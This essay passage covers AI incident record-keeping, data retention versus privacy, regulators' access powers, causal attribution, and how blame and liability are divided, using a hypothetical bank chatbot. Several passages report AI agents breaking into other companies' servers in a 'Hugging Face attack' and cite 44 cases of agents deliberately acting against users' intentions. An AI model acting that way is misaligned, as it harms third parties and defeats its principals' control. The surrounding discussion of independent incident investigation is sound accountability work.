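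EU law places a separate duty on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires them to "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The word "document" implies that providers must keep some record, but Article 55 doesn't specify which logs they must keep or for how long.

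### Keeping evidence and deleting personal data

BankGPT's conversations contain incomes, debts and family details. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets organisations keep identifiable personal data only as long as they need it for their purpose, and requires them to be able to show that they comply. *Documentation*, guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, recommends tracking every model update, so that an organisation can explain how one version reached a decision and why another might have decided differently.

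Protecting privacy and keeping records conflict mainly over conversations, retrieved customer files and written reasoning. Most of the configuration, including Template 14, the model's identifier and the filter settings, contains no customer's personal data, so privacy is a poor reason for deleting it.

A court can override a company's promise to delete user data, as a lawsuit in New York showed. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to know whether ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. On 13 May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered it to preserve all output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy commitments, but district judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

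OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but the company still had to keep data it had already saved under the order. In November Wang told it to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. Most of the people who wrote those chats had nothing to do with the case. Stein affirmed Wang's decision in January 2026.

The order did not cover customers with *zero-retention* contracts, under which the provider doesn't store prompts or outputs. Such a contract protects a bank's customers if the provider has a leak or receives a court order. But it also leaves an investigator no second copy to compare with the bank's log, so that log needs to be especially reliable.

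### Keeping less without losing everything

The bank could delete a conversation and keep only its hash. At 32 bytes each, hashes for 100,000 conversations a month would take up 3.2 megabytes. The bank could still check a customer's copy against the hash, but if nobody had a copy, the investigator would learn only that some conversation had taken place. Short messages need extra protection, because anyone can hash "yes" and "no" and see which one matches. Adding a secret random value to each message before hashing prevents this, but the bank must then keep that value too.

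**Separate keys.** The bank could instead encrypt each customer's conversations with a different key, and hash the encrypted text for its ledger. To delete a customer's data, it would destroy that customer's key. Every copy would become unreadable, even in old backups, and the hash chain would stay intact. However, an investigator running a forward query from a faulty catalogue page might need thousands of keys. Anyone who can destroy keys can also destroy evidence, so the bank should record each destruction in its audit trail and block it during a dispute. It could also split each key with an outside custodian so that neither could read a conversation alone, though this would add some delay.

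**Tiered retention.** Different records can have different lifetimes. For the bank, a plausible schedule would be:

| Record | Kept for | What an investigator loses afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversations and tool calls | One year, or longer after an application or complaint | What the customer read, and the chance to rerun it |
| A random 1% of conversations, with identifying details removed | Five years | Evidence of how often an old version gave bad advice |
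| Configurations, approvals, request numbers and hashes | The life of the mortgage | What was running and who had approved it |

A 1% sample of 100,000 monthly conversations would contain 1,000. The investigator could expect about ten examples of bad advice if it occurred in one conversation in 100, but might well find none if it occurred in one in 1,000. The disputed conversation would have only a 1% chance of being in the sample, so sampling helps much more with questions about the system than with one customer's complaint. Removing names does not guarantee anonymity, since an unusual job and a small town may together identify someone.

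### Who can demand the records

| Who asks | What they can demand | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Documents, data and, in some cases, source code | Its powers cover only certain systems and suspected breaches |
| Court | Evidence relevant to a case, and an order to preserve it | Somebody has to sue first |
| Affected person | A copy of their own personal data | This doesn't extend to the whole configuration |
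| Independent investigator | Whatever the company agrees to | The company can refuse |

Regulators have the broadest access. Under the amended Act, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), market surveillance authorities get full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to its training and test data, where their tasks require it. They can see source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other methods have proved insufficient.

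The Act also addresses the mortgage bank's biggest difficulty, which is that another company made the underlying model. If a national authority cannot finish its investigation because it lacks information about that model, it can ask the European Commission's AI Office to enforce access, and the AI Office must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. This helps the authority more than the bank, which has no such right and still depends on its contract.

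The Omnibus made the AI Office the main enforcer for many AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The European Union text lets the Office's officials enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal offices. They can also appoint independent experts and order a company to give access to its AI system and keep relevant data. A company that defies certain orders faces penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

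The AI Office has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine, but the minimum retention period for logs is six months. A retention order cannot recover data that a company has already deleted, so regulators should issue one as soon as they learn of a serious incident, even before they know which records matter.

An affected customer has fewer powers. Under the GDPR's right of access, they should be able to get their own conversation and affordability score, but generally not template 15 or the risk committee's minutes. They can complain to a regulator or sue, and a court may order the bank to disclose more.

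### Independent investigators

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a more systematic arrangement that METR had proposed before it investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation. AI companies would log every case of agents seriously violating their users' or developers' intentions, and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them. There would be many cases to choose from, since METR's earlier report on four developers documented 44 in which agents deliberately acted against users' intentions.

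Such an investigation would first establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. It would then look for the root cause, such as a stage of training that rewarded similar behaviour, and assess whether the company's planned fix would address it. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower initial investigations to get the basic facts sooner.

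METR wants investigators to have:

- complete transcripts or working copies of the environments
- the ability to run every model involved
- interviews with staff
- automated searches of the training data for similar incidents
- ideally, models retrained without parts of that data, to see whether the behaviour disappears

Its own investigation at OpenAI fell well short of this. The team could not run the main model behind the attack, an unreleased prototype, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and blocked its own researchers from using it too. The team therefore could not test what the model would have done under different instructions.

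Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access. Training data and methods are trade secrets, transcripts may contain customers' data or working attack techniques, and a model that can break into other companies' servers is dangerous to leave running. A frank report may also help people sue the company. Most of these reasons justify secure rooms and the confidentiality duties that the AI Act already imposes on regulators, but they don't justify letting the company under investigation decide what to withhold.

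Critics of the OpenAI arrangement want a neutral body with powers like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents. They argue that an investigator who hopes to be invited back cannot be fully independent, and that the law should compel companies to cooperate in sufficiently serious incidents. An independent body would also need a substantial budget, because METR relied on OpenAI to provide the AI it used to read the transcripts, and METR valued that AI use at about $400,000.

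The NTSB can demand evidence by subpoena and publishes its own findings, but it still draws on the manufacturer's engineers, who know the aircraft best. US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives witnesses less reason to withhold information. Air investigators can take a damaged flight recorder to their own laboratory, but an AI investigator would also need the authority to obtain a preserved copy of the model and enough computing power to run it.

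## Does a complete record show who is to blame?

Suppose the investigator of the mortgage complaint obtains everything: the preserved model, both templates, the approvals, and enough computing power to rerun the conversation thousands of times. This evidence can support three separate findings, which may point to different people.

| Finding | What the investigator has to establish | Most useful records |
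|---|---|---|
| Cause | Without a particular act or change, the harm would probably not have happened | Old and new configurations, the full input, reruns |
| Duty and power | Someone was supposed to prevent this kind of harm, knew or should have known of the risk, and could have acted | Approvals, test results, warnings, job descriptions, deadlines |
| Legal liability | A rule of law makes someone pay compensation or face a penalty | All of these, plus the contracts |

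The engineer's template may have caused the bad advice, while the product owner had the duty to test it and the bank has to compensate the customer. Case (2026) argues in *Operational Identity* that record systems should keep the identity of things separate from disputed conclusions about causes, law and blame. On this view, the bank's log should identify template 15 and the conversation, and any claim that the template caused the bad advice should go in a separate, signed report. People who reject that claim can then still use the log.

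### Calculating whether a change mattered

The investigator runs the customer's conversation 200 times under template 14 and 200 times under template 15, keeping everything else the same. The bad advice appears in 2 runs (1%) under the old template and 30 runs (15%) under the new one.

The complaint raises a narrower question. This customer did get bad advice under template 15, so how likely is it that template 14 would have spared them? Tian and Pearl, in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000), call this the *probability of necessity* and show that it has a minimum:

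probability of necessity ≥ 1 − (old rate / new rate) = 1 − 0.01/0.15 ≈ 93%

To see why, imagine 1,000 such conversations. About 150 go wrong under template 15, and about 10 would go wrong under template 14. Even if all 10 are among the 150, the other 140, or 93% of the 150, went wrong only because of the new template. The share is higher if template 15 also prevented some bad answers that template 14 would have given, and exactly this if it prevented none.

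The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **Nothing else differs between the groups.** Statisticians call this the absence of confounding. Reruns meet the condition if the investigator changes only the template. Complaint rates from real customers may not, for example if the bank gave template 15 first to people with complicated finances.
- **The reruns resemble the original conversation.** They need the original configuration and a realistic server load.
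- **The measured rates are close to the true ones.** Two bad answers are very few. A standard 95% interval for the ratio between the rates runs from about 3.6 to 62, and at the low end the minimum falls to about 72%.

Tian and Pearl also assume that fixed, if unknown, conditions determine each outcome, and they warn that this assumption fails for inherently random processes. A language model's output depends partly on chance, so it is unclear what "the same conversation" under template 14 would have been. It could mean reusing the random seed or making a fresh draw. A fresh draw would give 99%, but the minimum of 93% holds either way.

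American courts have often asked whether the new rate is more than double the old one. If it is, the minimum probability that the change caused the harm exceeds 50%, which satisfies the civil standard of "more probable than not". The rule is cautious, because a smaller ratio does not show that the change was probably harmless. If template 14 had produced bad advice 8% of the time, the minimum would be 47%, but the true probability could be far higher.

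Experiments can also understate a cause. In an invented example of Tian and Pearl's, a trial finds 16 deaths per 1,000 patients with a drug and 14 without it, which suggests that the drug caused only one in eight of the deaths among people who took it. Outside the trial, 2 of 1,000 patients who chose the drug died, as did 28 of 1,000 who refused it. At the trial's rate of 14 per 1,000, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The people who refused it account for all 28, so the drug must have killed both of the users who died. The bank should therefore record which customers received which template and what happened to them, as well as keep the means to rerun conversations. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) explains how knowing the way parts of a system affect one another can narrow the range further.

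### When two changes cause harm together

Now suppose the provider updated its model in the same week as the bank changed its template. The investigator tests all four combinations and finds these rates of bad advice:

| | Template 14 | Template 15 |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 1% | 1% |
| **New model** | 1% | 15% |

Reversing either change brings the rate back to 1%. By the same calculation as before, the template and the model update were each necessary for at least 93% of the bad answers. These figures cannot be shares of the blame, since they add up to 186%. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* calls for measured contributions, which one could get by giving each change half of the 14-point increase. But that split is a convention, and no further rerun could show that 50:50 is fairer than 80:20.

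An investigator who tests only one change will also get a misleading answer, because the result will be correct but incomplete. The bank will blame its engineer if it compares the two templates on the new model, and the provider if it compares the two models under template 15.

Such cases are probably common, since Ojewale and colleagues observe that failures emerge where one organisation's work meets another's. *Position is Power* (2025) gives the example of a model that starts to show bias against a group of people. A company may be unable to tell whether the cause is its own prompt, a prompt that another company added earlier, or the combination of the two.

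Blame is also hard to assign if either change alone would have raised the rate to 15% and both together would have left it there, because reversing only one would make no difference. The engineer and the provider could each say that the advice would have been bad anyway. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, points out that accepting this excuse from one person means accepting it from everyone, which leaves nobody responsible. He counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome without the other sufficient cause. With the four combinations on record, the investigator can apply that test by comparing each change alone with the original state.

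Blame between the engineer and the provider depends on what each knew and could do, which the table of rates does not show. If the provider announced its update a month ahead and advised customers to retest their prompts, the bank is mostly at fault for not doing so. But if the provider changed the model without notice, the bank had no reason to retest.

### Many hands, in several companies

Thompson (1980) described what political theorists call the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. He rejected the usual solutions of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the whole organisation, and argued for judging each person by what they caused and what they could have done differently.

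Thompson later explained how to judge the usual excuses. Ignorance does not excuse a manager who chose not to know, or who should have expected mistakes of that general kind. The product owner can be blamed without having foreseen the exact sentence that misled the customer, if it was obvious that an untested template might give bad advice. People who say they had no choice usually had only unattractive choices, so the investigator should find out what those were. Thompson admits that even if each person gets a fair share of blame, much of the harm may be left unaccounted for, because everyone's individual mistakes may be small compared with the harm.

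The people who contribute to an AI system are spread across several companies. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term *accountability horizon* for the point beyond which a company cannot see who else is involved. Most companies can see only one or two steps along the supply chain. The provider doesn't know how each customer uses its model, and the customer doesn't know how the provider built it, so perhaps nobody knows enough to assess the risk of the whole system.

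Contracts make it harder to assign blame. Providers reserve the right to change or withdraw a service at will, and disclaim responsibility for what happens when people use it. Cobbe, Veale and Singh note that in data-protection cases the EU's highest court has looked at who really controlled the data, whatever the contract said. That seems the right approach for blame too. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. A provenance record can supply evidence on all four, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give each.

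### Blame falls on the nearest person

People deciding who is to blame may be biased towards blaming whoever was closest to the accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples to protect the passengers. The operator had little control but takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the system and the people who built it.

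Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. It later emerged that managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a pipe, and that workers had been told to cut corners when they tested valves. An accurate log of the operators' actions would have supported the newspapers' version. The bank's log of a loan officer's click could mislead in the same way if it omitted the officer's working conditions.

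Experiments suggest that this bias extends to AI. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) described lending mistakes at a bank to about 1,800 people in four studies. A human employee worked with either an AI system or a human colleague, and nothing indicated which team member was at fault. On a 100-point scale, participants held the employee 7 to 14 points more responsible when the partner was an AI, even when they had to imagine being that employee. They apparently saw the AI as less free to act on its own. The mistakes were imaginary, so real colleagues with careers at stake might judge differently.

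Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each, such as one where an AI system deleted a company's data. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked for a new division.

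When the AI was excluded, some of its share of the blame went to the user or the victim, rather than all of it going to the deploying company, in 73% of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI. Part of this came from rescaling the shares to total 100%. Even after allowing for that, users or victims received extra blame in 27% of the verdicts. One juror had given the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. With the AI excluded, the juror raised the victim's share to 25% and lowered the company's to 30%.

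When one party had a greater duty or more power to prevent the harm than another, the jurors gave that party at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons. But when a juror considered two parties equal on cause, duty and power, the juror gave them shares of the fault within 10 percentage points of each other only 37% of the time. Better records of duty and power might therefore help people rank the parties, but people who accept the same facts may still disagree on percentages.

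### Assigning duties before anything goes wrong

The best way to handle the problem of many hands is to decide in advance who must prevent which failures. Thompson proposes that after a failure, an organisation should separate individual mistakes from flaws in its structure, then name people to watch for such flaws and correct them. If they neglect this duty and another failure follows, it is clear whom to blame, however many others contributed. The study director in Good Laboratory Practice is one such person. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025) recommends a written matrix that names an owner for each task, including validation, deployment approval, daily operation, incident response and redress for users.

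For the combination that caused the bad advice, the bank's matrix might contain these entries:

| Duty | Holder | Power the holder needs | Record that tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce each model update 30 days ahead | The provider, by contract | Control over its release dates | The notice, with its date |
| Retest the templates with every new model | The bank's head of testing | Access to the new model before release | All test results, including failures |
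| Stop a release that fails | A risk officer | Authority to overrule the product owner | The decision and its reasons |
| Give loan officers time to review drafts | The head of lending | Control of staffing and targets | The target and the actual review times |

The third column matters most because a risk officer who has the duty to stop a release but no authority to do so is just another person to blame. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) likewise argues that recording a customer company as the owner of an AI system does not make that company responsible for parts it cannot control.

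Thompson wants these overseers to be independent and knowledgeable, but concedes that the two conflict, since insiders know most. He also warns against giving one body two incompatible jobs. Before the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the same US agency promoted offshore drilling and regulated its safety. Similarly, a product owner whose bonus depends on how many people use BankGPT should not also decide whether it is safe to release.

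A responsibility matrix cannot cover a risk that nobody foresaw, but it can name someone to investigate unexpected problems. That person would be accountable for ignoring a warning, but not for failing to predict the problem.

### How the law divides the cost

The same finding of fault can lead to very different payments under different legal rules. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an American victim who lost $100,000 and was 1% at fault. The victim recovers $99,000 under *comparative negligence* but nothing under *contributory negligence*. Under *joint and several liability*, a company that was 1% at fault may have to pay the victim's entire compensation if the main culprit has no money. Even with BankGPT's logs, an investigator could not predict which outcome applies without knowing the law of the state concerned.

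The law can also avoid the question of fault. Under *strict liability*, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends this to software, including AI systems, and member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

The Directive also helps victims when the company holds the evidence, as is often the case. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. Under Article 10, the court must presume that the product was defective if the company does not comply, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. The Directive's preamble gives the example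 of a product without the logging that the law requires, so a company that ignores the AI Act's logging rules, once they apply, could also have its product presumed defective.

A claimant who has proved a defect may still struggle to show that it caused the harm. The court must presume that it did if the harm is typical of that defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect is likely, or that it likely caused the harm. The company can rebut all these presumptions, and good provenance records would be its best way to do so.

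Article 9 covers only evidence at the company's disposal, so the presumption may not apply to a company that had deleted its logs on schedule before anyone complained. The Directive would also be little help to the mortgage customer, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, and an unsuitable mortgage causes a purely financial loss.

### A lawsuit about what the logs mean

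*Raine v. OpenAI* shows how two sides can argue from the same record. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. In their complaint, they quoted the chats at length and alleged that OpenAI's moderation system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. They argued that the company could therefore see the danger and had the means to intervene.

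In November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said that the complaint had quoted the chats selectively, and that over the full chat history ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. It also argued that he had broken its terms of use.

Both sides relied on the chats and mainly disputed what they implied. The flags are evidence about what the company knew and what it could do, so they would matter even if the full conversations were public. As with the mortgage customer, rerunning the conversations could not show what Adam Raine would have done if the replies had been different.

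California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack may depend on a similar distinction. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes it as a test of how laws written for people apply when a company's AI agents break them. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Records of what OpenAI's staff knew about the message boards from May would be more relevant to that claim than the agents' written admissions that the attack was out of scope, because the admissions are not evidence of what staff could foresee.

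### Does the threat of blame make people hide mistakes?

The strongest reason to keep blame out of records is that people who expect punishment write less down. Aviation has tried protecting people who report their mistakes. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes. In Denmark, a 2001 law protected air traffic controllers who reported their own mistakes, and reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year.

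This is good evidence that protection produces more reports, but weaker evidence that it improves safety, because reports can rise without accidents falling, and some of the new reports may have been trivial.

Leaving individuals out altogether also causes problems. The official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately avoided assigning individual blame, which Thompson argues weakened its recommendations. Its report stated that "information was not shared" without identifying who had failed to share it, so readers could not tell which jobs needed to change. He accepts that investigators need not publish names or punish anyone, but they must know who made which decision to distinguish a person's mistake from a badly designed job.

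Aviation keeps both kinds of record. A pilot's confidential report is separate from the flight recorder, which runs whether or not the pilot wants it to. The bank could do the same by keeping its configurations, approvals and transcripts as ordinary evidence and protecting voluntary reports of near misses and honest mistakes. An engineer who noticed odd answers from template 15 on its first day might then report them in time for the bank to withdraw it. The protection should not cover anyone who falsified an approval or deleted a log. A court might still order the bank to hand over the reports unless the law shielded them.
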